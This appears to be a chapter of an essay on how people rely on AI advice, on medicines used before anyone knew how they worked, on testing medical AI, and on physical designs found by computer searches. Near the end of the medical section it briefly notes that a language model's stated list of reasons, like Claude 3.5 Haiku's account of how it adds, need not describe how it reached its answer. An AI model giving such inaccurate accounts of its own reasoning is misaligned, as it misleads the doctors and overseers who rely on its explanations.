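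ELIZA's users show how easily people see understanding in a machine, but we can learn little from them about reliance, because the program gave almost no advice to follow and Weizenbaum's evidence was a few anecdotes. Today's chatbots do give advice, and researchers can count how often people follow it when it is wrong.

### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading its explanations. A model answering a multiple-choice question gives each option a probability, which users don't normally see. The researchers treated the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".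 They then showed 301 people questions with the models' answers and explanations, and asked each person to judge how likely 40 of the answers were to be right.

If we pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, a perfect judge would always be more confident in the right one, and someone guessing would be more confident in it half the time. The models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer only 59 or 60 per cent of the time. The models' probabilities therefore held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but readers could get very little of it from the explanations.

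People also overestimated how often the models were right. For GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better than the rest. Some of this error may have arisen because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so anyone who expected a chatbot's usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

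In a second experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long ones had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. In the comparison of right and wrong answers, people scored 54 per cent with long explanations and 57 per cent with none. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be part of the cause, because developers adjust models towards the answers that people prefer, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones.

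The models in this study are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on such questions. But readers who can't recognise a wrong answer still can't when wrong answers are rare, and they have fewer chances to find that out.

### Following wrong advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people change their minds when a chatbot gives them bad advice. Students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, even if it was false.

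The model was right in all of the first four conversations for some students and wrong in all four for others. It always disagreed with the student in the fifth. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others never did. The table shows how many adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Fifth question | Correct answers shown? | Model right four times before | Model wrong four times before |
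|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One the student had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| One the student had confidently got right | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who never saw the correct answers relied on the model about equally whether it had always been right or always been wrong; the difference between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance. In the last two rows, the model always argued for the wrong answer, against students who had been 95 per cent confident on average.

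Some of this reliance was reasonable. A student who knows little about a question and has seen the model get four out of four right has good reason to follow it. Students who weren't shown the correct answers had only the conversations to go on, and chatbots usually do well on questions like these unless they are told to mislead. The 61 per cent in the first row is harder to defend, because those students had just learned that the model was wrong four times running. With only two answers to choose from, they could have taken its advice as a good sign that the other answer was right.

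Knowing something about the subject helped. The first conversation was always about a question on which the student felt confident. When the model disagreed with the student in that conversation, in the first two experiments, it persuaded the student 84 per cent of the time if it was arguing for the right answer and 57 per cent if it was arguing for a wrong one. On questions that students were unsure about, arguing for the right answer gave the model no such advantage. A doctor who knows preeclampsia well is therefore probably better protected against wrong answers than these students were, though least so in the unfamiliar cases where she most wants help.

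Jones and colleagues also gave some students a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer without giving reasons. On the final question, both the hint and the conversation always favoured the wrong answer. Conversation more than doubled reliance on this advice, with 42 per cent of students following the model after talking to it and 17 per cent following the hint.

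In a further experiment, adults recruited online took advice from either GPT-5 or another person, both given the same instruction to persuade. Participants advised by GPT-5 ended up with the answer it argued for in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 65 per cent for those advised by a person. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94 per cent realised that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person was not why they followed its advice.

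These figures probably exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because developers don't normally tell a chatbot to talk people out of correct answers. Still, they show that users have little protection when a chatbot confidently defends a mistake.

### Explanations and relying too little

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations in words made people somewhat readier to accept good AI advice but didn't help them catch bad advice. When the advice was right, 69.9 per cent of people followed it without an explanation and 74.6 per cent with one. When it was wrong, people corrected it 40.0 per cent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

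These people relied too much on wrong advice and too little on right advice. We can work out what the second mistake cost them. If the AI is right in a fraction *a* of cases, people who behave as they did with explanations are right in

0.746*a* + 0.377(1 − *a*)

of them. This is more than *a* only if *a* is below about 0.60. With an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time, they would be right only 67 per cent of the time, and would do better to follow it blindly. The calculation assumes that people would behave in the same way with a more accurate AI, which they might not if they knew how accurate it was.

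In a milder case, Steyvers and colleagues found that participants usually chose the model's answer, but when they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time and the model 39 per cent. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, note that a person with an AI often does better than a person alone, but that researchers still struggle to get the pair to outperform both the person and the AI working separately. For that to happen, the person has to overrule the AI mostly when it is wrong.

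In 2015, before today's chatbots existed, Berkeley Dietvorst and others described *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use accurate systems. People who had watched a statistical forecast make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even if they had seen the human do worse. Other studies found that people gave more weight to advice from a computer than from a person. Both findings can be true, since people may begin with high expectations of a machine and then lose too much trust in it after its first visible error.

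### What corrects reliance

Feedback made the biggest difference in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Students who saw the correct answers started with high trust in the model but soon relied on it less if it kept getting things wrong. People can therefore keep trusting an unreliable chatbot if they don't notice its mistakes. This kind of feedback is scarce outside a laboratory. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and a doctor may wait weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right.

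A model could instead flag its uncertain answers for the doctor. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin some explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and readers lowered their confidence accordingly. In the cases where the wording matched the model's own probability, people were better at judging whether the answers were right. Their own choices did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you which other answer is right. Unlike these readers, the doctor can order another test or ask a colleague.

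Such warnings are only as reliable as the model's stated confidence. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that language models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A doctor who relied on the model's stated confidence would get too little warning about the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

Explanations can also help if they show where a system is likely to fail. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites evidence that people judge better when to rely on a system if they are given such explanations rather than general accounts of its reasoning. It also cites studies in which people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the problem before deciding. This takes effort, and a busy doctor may skip it when she can.

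Links to sources have mixed effects. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites one study in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers and another in which citations raised trust even though the sources hardly supported the claim. Citations protect only readers who open them, and the people who most need to check may be the least likely to. In the fact-checking experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

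### Scientists who get the right answer

All these remedies help people avoid wrong answers, but a scientist can get right answers from an AI system and still be mistaken about how much she understands. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett describe this danger in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024). They sort scientists' hopes for AI into four roles. An *Oracle* reads the literature and suggests hypotheses, a *Surrogate* produces data in place of measurements or human participants, a *Quant* analyses data too complex for people, and an *Arbiter* judges papers and grant proposals.

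They argue that scientists who trust AI in these roles are vulnerable to three illusions. One is the illusion of explanatory depth, which other researchers had found in people who overestimated how well they understood zips. A scientist whose Quant predicts something with 97 per cent accuracy may believe she can explain it. She could be very wrong, as shown by the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly without Newton's law.

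The *illusion of exploratory breadth* affects a whole field. If AI tools make some questions easier to study, scientists will study those questions more, and may come to think they are covering every hypothesis worth testing. Similarly, when psychologists moved their studies online, questionnaires became more common and observations of behaviour less common, because questionnaires are easier to run on a website. A field that replaced its participants with Surrogates might likewise neglect whatever a language model can't simulate.

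The third, the *illusion of objectivity*, is the belief that an AI system has no point of view, or that it can represent everyone's. But its outputs reflect its training data and its developers' choices. An Arbiter trained on past reviews could repeat the reviewers' prejudices while seeming more impartial than they did.

The evidence is strongest for the illusion of explanatory depth. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people who had searched the internet for explanations, and students who had answered test questions with an AI's help, overestimated their own knowledge. But neither experiment was about working scientists, and Messeri and Crockett ran none of their own. The other two illusions are predictions about how whole fields will develop, which are much harder to test. Using a predictive model also doesn't commit anyone to an illusion, because a scientist can rely on its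 predictions while knowing that she can't explain them.

Messeri and Crockett don't want scientists to give up AI, and they see little risk in scientists using it for work they could do themselves, such as writing routine code. For other work, they doubt that more accurate systems will remove the danger, since people may trust a more convincing system even more. Researchers could test the claim about explanatory depth by repeating Rozenblit and Keil's experiment with scientists who had studied a phenomenon using an AI model. If trying to explain the phenomenon lowered their ratings of their own understanding more than it lowered those of colleagues who had worked without AI, the model would have added to the illusion.

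## Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Like a scientist who relies on predictions she can't explain, doctors used some of their best treatments for decades, or even centuries, before anyone knew how they worked. These treatments were opaque to everyone, like the black boxes Lem expected engineers to build, whereas a television is opaque only to its users.

In 1747 James Lind, the surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, had twelve patients with scurvy, a disease that makes the gums bleed and eventually kills. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that he fed them all the same food, divided them into pairs, and gave each pair a different remedy. The remedies were cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, seawater, a paste of plant extracts, and two oranges and a lemon a day. The two men who ate the fruit recovered within a week and then nursed the others, according to *An inflection point in global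 public health*. Scientists did not identify vitamin C, which the fruit had supplied, until 1928.

The German company Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899. People had been taking it for 72 years when the British pharmacologist John Vane discovered its main mechanism in 1971. Aspirin disables an enzyme that makes prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain, fever and inflammation.

Surgeons began operating under general anaesthesia in the 1840s, but researchers still dispute how it works. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics that dissolve more easily in oil work at lower doses, which suggested that they act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics can act on a protein even when no membrane is present, and most researchers now think that proteins in nerve cells are the main targets. Propofol mostly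 strengthens signals that quieten these cells, while ketamine mostly blocks signals that excite them. Researchers disagree about which proteins matter for inhaled gases, whether the membranes play any part, and how changes in separate cells make a person lose consciousness.

Anaesthetists can choose a dose without settling how anaesthetics work. For an inhaled gas, they start from the concentration at which half of patients in experiments didn't move when a surgeon cut the skin. They watch the patient's pulse, blood pressure and breathing throughout the operation and adjust the dose accordingly.

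### What a randomised trial shows

The explorer James Cook relied on sauerkraut to prevent scurvy. *Scurvy* reports that none of his 112 sailors died of the disease on his voyage of 1772 to 1775. But they also ate fresh plants whenever they could land, and he had no crew without sauerkraut to compare them with, so he couldn't tell which food had protected them. Lind did compare remedies, though he gave each one to only two men. The U.S. Naval Institute calls his experiment the first randomised trial, but he didn't report assigning the remedies by chance.

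In 1948 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues published a trial that did use chance. They tested streptomycin, an antibiotic, against tuberculosis:

1. They chose 107 patients with the same severe form of the disease and decided in advance what to measure.
2. Random numbers determined that 55 patients would get streptomycin and bed rest, and 52 bed rest alone. If doctors had chosen, they might have given the drug to the patients they thought most likely to recover. With random numbers, only luck can make the groups differ at the start, even in ways that nobody has thought of.
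3. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, and 14 of the other 52.
4. The remaining question is how easily luck could have produced this gap. If the drug did nothing, the same 18 patients would have died in either group. The probability that four or fewer of them landed in the streptomycin group is

Σ C(18, k) · C(89, 55 − k) / C(107, 55), for k from 0 to 4,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. This comes to about 0.006, or 1 in 160. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the drug is the only other systematic difference between the groups.

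None of these steps relies on knowing what streptomycin does to bacteria. The conclusion also applies only to the one course of treatment the researchers tried, given alongside bed rest to one kind of patient. In many patients the bacteria became resistant, so nobody could assume a longer course would help more. Researchers needed another trial to show that a second drug slowed the resistance.

Trials can't cover every case a doctor meets. Ten medicines can form 45 pairs, even before counting different doses or patients with other diseases. Knowing how a medicine works helps fill these gaps. Aspirin disables an enzyme that blood platelets need to clot normally, and platelets can't make more of it, which explains why a small daily dose is enough to help prevent heart attacks. Ibuprofen occupies the same enzyme for a few hours and can keep aspirin from reaching it, so a doctor who knows this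 has reason to worry about patients who take both.

Knowing how a drug works doesn't reveal all its dangers. In the early 1980s, about ten years after Vane discovered how aspirin works, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who had the illness with children who didn't.

### Limes instead of lemons

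The British navy introduced lemon juice 42 years after Lind had described his cure. The James Lind Library defends the officials for at least the first thirty years of that delay, because Lind's book was only one of many suggestions they were receiving about scurvy. Lind had also recommended a concentrated juice made by heating. Heat destroys much of the vitamin C, so people who tested the concentrate saw no benefit.

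Lind had suggested that lemons worked because they were acidic. According to the BBC's *James Lind*, this idea led the navy in the 1860s to try limes, which were cheaper and came from a new British plantation in the Caribbean. Limes are also acidic but contain only about half as much vitamin C. Scurvy can take four to eight months to appear on a poor diet. By then steamships had shortened many voyages, so most crews reached fresh food before anyone could notice the difference.

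The *Investigator* sailed to the Arctic in 1850 with lemon juice, and its crew stayed almost free of scurvy for two years despite great hardship. The *Alert* and the *Discovery* went north in 1875 with lime juice, and their crews suffered badly from scurvy at the end of the first winter. Yet *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) still described it as "an article of medical faith" that antiscorbutics, especially the daily dose of lime juice, had practically wiped out scurvy among sailors.

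In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) use this history to argue that medicine needs explanations as well as trials. Lind's trial could not explain why lemons worked better than limes, or why the juice stopped working after boiling or contact with copper. These questions made people doubt a cure that worked, and they went unanswered until the discovery of vitamin C.

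The navy suffered from not knowing the mechanism, but also from believing in a false one. Without the acidity theory, it would have had less reason to expect limes to work as well as lemons. Lind's trial contained evidence against the theory, because the men who took vinegar or sulphuric acid had not recovered as the fruit-eaters did. Learning about vitamin C would have revealed the mistake, but that was not possible in the 1860s. The navy could have discovered it then by giving lemon juice to some crews and lime juice to others on long voyages.

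### London's case for testing first

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors should look for tested accuracy in AI systems before they look for explanations. People expect experts to explain their decisions, and a structural engineer can, because engineers know most of the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Lithium, for example, has steadied the moods of people with bipolar disorder for half a century, and nobody is sure why.

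Medical explanations are also often wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, however good the theory behind them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast cancer operations, because they believed it made the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped early because the people taking the supplements were getting lung cancer and dying more often than those who weren't.

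London concluded that a careful test in medicine is often better evidence than a plausible explanation. If a hospital chooses a less accurate model because people can follow its reasoning, more patients may get the wrong diagnosis. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice". He didn't think one high score was enough, though. He argued that regulators should approve a system for stated uses, as they approve a drug for stated conditions. Its developers should first test it on data from varied hospitals and in a trial against usual care, and hospitals should keep checking it afterwards.

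Critics reply that a model helps patients only through the doctor who uses it. A doctor may do better with a slightly weaker model than with a stronger one she can't question, if seeing why the weaker model gave its answer helps her notice its mistakes. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* claims that even approximate explanations can make doctors who work with AI more accurate. This may be true of some explanations, but people in the experiment described earlier were no better at catching wrong advice when it came with an explanation in words. London could accept the criticism and still put testing first, by testing the doctor and the model together.

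### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large American project in the mid-1990s in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. In one set of data, the best network had an *AUC* of 86 per cent, which means that if you picked one patient who died and one who survived, it would give the higher risk to the one who died 86 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each finding, scored 77 per cent.

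The team also trained a program that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. In a talk summarised in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalled asking the project's doctors about it. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died.

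Boge and Mosig explain a notation that makes the problem clear. The program had learned p(death | asthma), which is how often asthmatic patients die under usual care. To decide whom to treat at home, a hospital needs

p(death | asthma, do(send home)),

where "do" means that someone intervenes and sends the patient home. The first probability was low because hospitals did not send these patients home.

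Nobody found the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the team assumed the networks had learned it too. The team could have corrected them for asthma, but they were more worried about similar patterns they didn't know about, such as one wrongly linking pregnancy to lower risk. So they chose logistic regression for use on patients. It had also learned the false asthma rule, but they could see the weight and change it by hand.

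People found this fault because they had an explanation of the model's predictions and help from doctors who knew how hospitals treated asthma. The usual test on held-back patients could not have revealed it, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the predictions about them were correct.

London drew a different lesson. He argued that a model like this one correctly predicts who is likely to die under standard care, and that the mistake is to use it for another decision. By his reasoning, the hospital would have to test the model on the decision it was meant to guide. A trial that used the model to decide whom to send home would probably have revealed the problem, but asthmatic patients might have died. The team could read the model's rule without putting any patient at risk. London is right that the model predicted the wrong thing for this decision,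 but the team noticed the problem because they could read one of the models.

They also might not have had to give up accuracy. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 pneumonia patients with a newer kind of readable model. It gives each patient the score

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one finding, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of findings. Anyone can look at the curve for age and see how much each year adds to the risk. The model reached an AUC of 85.8 per cent, compared with 84.3 for logistic regression and 84.6 for random forests, a method that is hard to read. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about two points on these data, so the readable model roughly matched it. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and two more that the researchers suspected had a similar cause. Chronic lung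 disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk.

### The sepsis model that did worse outside

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors have to treat it quickly. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which offered them a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The first version was a form of logistic regression, which is simple compared with a neural network, but it was proprietary and therefore opaque to its users, though not to Epic.

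*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which Andrew Wong and others published in 2021, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model's AUC was 63 per cent, whereas Epic had reported 76 to 83. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

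In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained why. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical value. The Michigan team left out scores recorded after a clinician had stepped in, since an alert by then comes too late to help.

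Outsiders found the fault by testing the model, and the explanation came afterwards. The fault had more to do with how Epic had built and checked the model than with anything hidden in its arithmetic. If Epic had published the inputs, readers might have become suspicious sooner, because the inputs included antibiotics, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. But only a test could show how much worse the model did in practice.

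### Newer tests of medical AI

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, which makes it harder to interpret than the first, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. To compare the systems, they chose the alert score at which the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases in each one.

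| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

These results are about as good as, or better than, the 83 to 86 per cent Epic had reported, and the new version beat the old one in all four systems. So the less readable model was more accurate, which London would have thought quite possible.

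The differences between the rows show a weakness in the comparison with drugs. An aspirin tablet contains the same substance in every hospital, but a model's scores depend on what kinds of patients a hospital has, which tests it orders and how quickly the results arrive. At Michigan, the researchers had to exclude 30 per cent of the sepsis cases because these patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model isn't reliable that early without one. Boge and Mosig describe a more extreme case, in which a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognise images from an emergency-room machine, where more of the patients had pneumonia, a clue that would be useless in another hospital. London advises testing a system on varied data, but each hospital should also check the system on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

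In the study by Wong and colleagues, doctors were already seeing the new model's alerts, and patients counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert could therefore prompt the orders that made it count as correct. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates hadn't changed after the hospitals introduced the new version, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. They also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

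A Swedish trial of breast screening, called MASAI, came closer to the standard of the streptomycin trial. Researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray, or to screening in which an AI system was used to mark suspicious areas and choose whether one or two radiologists should read it. In results from 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per thousand women with the AI system and 5.0 without it, and did 44 per cent fewer readings with it. Like the streptomycin trial, MASAI provides good evidence that the method works but doesn't explain how. It also doesn't show that a different AI system, or a later version of the same one, would do as well.

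Regulators ask for both testing and explanation. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI medical devices report how well they work for different groups of patients and plan how to monitor them after release. Ferrario and colleagues point out that good overall results can hide high error rates in some groups. But under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors isn't regulated as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its advice, so that they needn't rely mainly on the software. A language model that lists its reasons may seem to meet this condition, even if its list, like Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, doesn't describe how it reached the answer.

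## Physical effects found by machines in a circuit, a detector and a plasma

James Lind didn't know why oranges and lemons cured scurvy, but he knew what he was giving his patients. Engineers and physicists sometimes start out knowing less, because they have a computer program search for something that works and it returns a circuit or an instrument that no person would have designed. They then have to find out what it does as well as why it works.

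### A circuit that nobody designed

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran such a search in 1996 and described it in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). He used a chip of small logic cells. A computer could set each cell's function and its connections to neighbouring cells. The search used 100 cells in one corner of the chip, and a string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, specified a complete circuit.

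The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by putting out five volts for one and zero volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson allowed no clock and no parts outside the chip. A signal crosses one cell in less than five billionths of a second, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than half a microsecond, while the faster tone stays high for 50 microseconds at a time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

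The search imitated natural selection:

1. The program began with 50 random strings of bits.
2. It set up the chip according to each string in turn and played the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. The score depended on how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones.
3. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents in the old generation, preferring those with high scores. Usually it joined parts of two parents, and it flipped two or three bits at random.
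4. It repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks.

None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out five volts whatever the input. After 220 generations the best circuit more or less copied its input to its output, and by generation 1,400 it was producing strange waveforms that gradually became more useful. Thompson wrote that these waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers use logic gates as on-off switches, but the gates are small groups of transistors that amplify a voltage, and the evolved circuit used them as amplifiers. From about generation 4,100 it made no mistakes that he could see.

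Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced the wires and found that only about half the cells had any path to the output. Next, a program held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and left it there if the circuit worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that the circuit needed. Some of them had no path to the output, yet holding one of these constant severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells might affect their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields, but he didn't establish which.

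So Thompson could explain every step of the search, and he knew which cells mattered, but he couldn't say how they told the tones apart. When he tested the circuit, it gave a steady five volts for every frequency above 4.5 kilohertz and a steady zero for every frequency below 1.6, so it hadn't merely adapted to two particular tones. During the search the chip had stayed within five degrees of about 31°C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. But when he heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output sometimes flickered to the wrong voltage. He could explain why temperature mattered. Without a clock, the circuit could measure time only by how fast its own components reacted, and that depends on temperature.

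Thompson's 1997 paper doesn't report testing the circuit on other chips, though popular accounts often say it failed on them. He expected trouble because no two chips are exactly alike. He did move the circuit to another part of the same chip, where its score fell by about 7 per cent. Another of the final 50 circuits came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score in the new position, and after 100 more generations the search had produced a circuit with a perfect score.

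Thompson proposed running future searches on about ten chips at once, taken from different batches and held at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. This would widen the range of conditions tested without anyone having to understand the result. He admitted that it might fail, because no search can cover every combination of conditions.

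### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from violent events such as collisions between black holes. LIGO, an American observatory, detects them by sending laser light up and down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

Physicists spent decades designing LIGO, but they could consider only a tiny share of the possible layouts. Even ten mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two, can be arranged in more than 100 million ways. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari's *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), published in *Physical Review X* in 2025, describes Urania, a program that searches for better layouts. Nobody has built any of the detectors it designed, so their advantages are predictions from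 a simulator.

Urania always started from the same grid of beam splitters, each surrounded by four mirrors. Making a mirror almost completely transparent has nearly the same effect as removing it, so the program could change the layout by changing numbers. A grid of nine beam splitters is described by up to 187 numbers, including distances, laser powers and the masses of mirrors. Urania ran a thousand searches at once, adjusting these numbers in small steps to improve a score. The score rewarded sensitivity over a chosen range of frequencies and penalized laser light strong enough to distort the optics or blind the light sensors. Urania also removed parts that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time, or roughly 170 years on one processor.

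Krenn and colleagues compared the results with Voyager, a planned successor to the present LIGO detectors. They also tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each target, so that any remaining advantage had to come from a better layout. The table shows the largest gain in sensitivity at any frequency in the range.

| Target | Frequencies | Gain over Voyager | Gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|---|
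| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Exploding stars | 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars that have just merged | 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

In the second row, much of the gain came from tuning, which engineers could have done without Urania. The average gains were smaller than these maximums, at 1.6 times for exploding stars and 4.1 times for merged neutron stars. A detector that reaches 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space. These figures account for quantum noise and noise from the lasers, but not noise from heat.

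Rana Adhikari, who had led work on improving LIGO, recalled in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that the first designs looked "like alien things", with no sense of symmetry or beauty. His team had to work out how to simplify the designs before it could begin to understand them, and understanding them took months. He estimated that LIGO would have been 10 or 15 per cent more sensitive from the beginning if its builders had known these ideas.

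The search produced more than 50 designs that beat the tuned Voyager, and the paper explains three of them in detail. All three feed laser light into the arms from the side, whereas LIGO splits a single beam at the corner. The all-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager uses one 152-watt laser. It also sends the light through an extra three-kilometre cavity on its way to the sensor. Adhikari's team concluded that the extra cavity probably reduced quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried.

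In the detector design for observing exploding stars, light bounces between two mirrors that weigh only ten grams. The light pushes the mirrors, and their movement changes the light. This makes the signal about a thousand times stronger but increases the quantum noise only slightly. The physicists checked this explanation by making the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulator, so that light could no longer move them, and the strong amplification disappeared.

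The researchers found the detector design for merged neutron stars the least intuitive. They could not fully explain the program's original design, so they accepted a simpler version that they could explain, with half the sensitivity.

People have built an experiment designed by a related program. A group led by Mario Krenn, the first author of the detector paper, used the program to plan experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light that share a single quantum state. According to Quanta Magazine, a student used it to look for a way to entangle two photons that had never interacted. Physicists had had a method since 1993, but the program's design looked nothing like it, and Krenn was convinced the design was wrong. A separate mathematical analysis showed that it would work. The design used an idea from another area of optics, which made the experiment simpler. In December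 2024 a team in China reported building the experiment and confirming that it worked. This is a good sign for such programs, but a tabletop experiment with a few photons is far easier to build than a detector with arms kilometres long.

### Particles that push without being pushed back

By contrast, physicists at Emory University trained a network that had to account for measurements of real particles. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes their study of dusty plasma, a gas of electrons and positively charged ions with small solid particles floating in it. Saturn's rings contain dusty plasma.

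The researchers floated between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a plasma above a metal plate. A magnet made the plasma swirl and kept the spheres moving, so pairs passed each other at many different distances. Smaller groups tended to settle into a rotating crystal, which would have shown much less about how the force depends on distance. A scanning laser tracked each sphere in three dimensions. The recording of the 15-sphere experiment lasts only 49 seconds.

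The spheres are negatively charged and repel one another. But ions stream down past each sphere and gather underneath it in a positively charged wake. The lower of two spheres is attracted to the wake of the one above it, while the upper sphere is further from the lower one's wake, so the two exert unequal forces on each other. Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, still holds when the forces on the flowing ions are included.

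Yu and colleagues built their model around an equation for the horizontal acceleration of each sphere:

acceleration of *i* = Σⱼ fᵢⱼ + fᵢ(surroundings) − γᵢvᵢ

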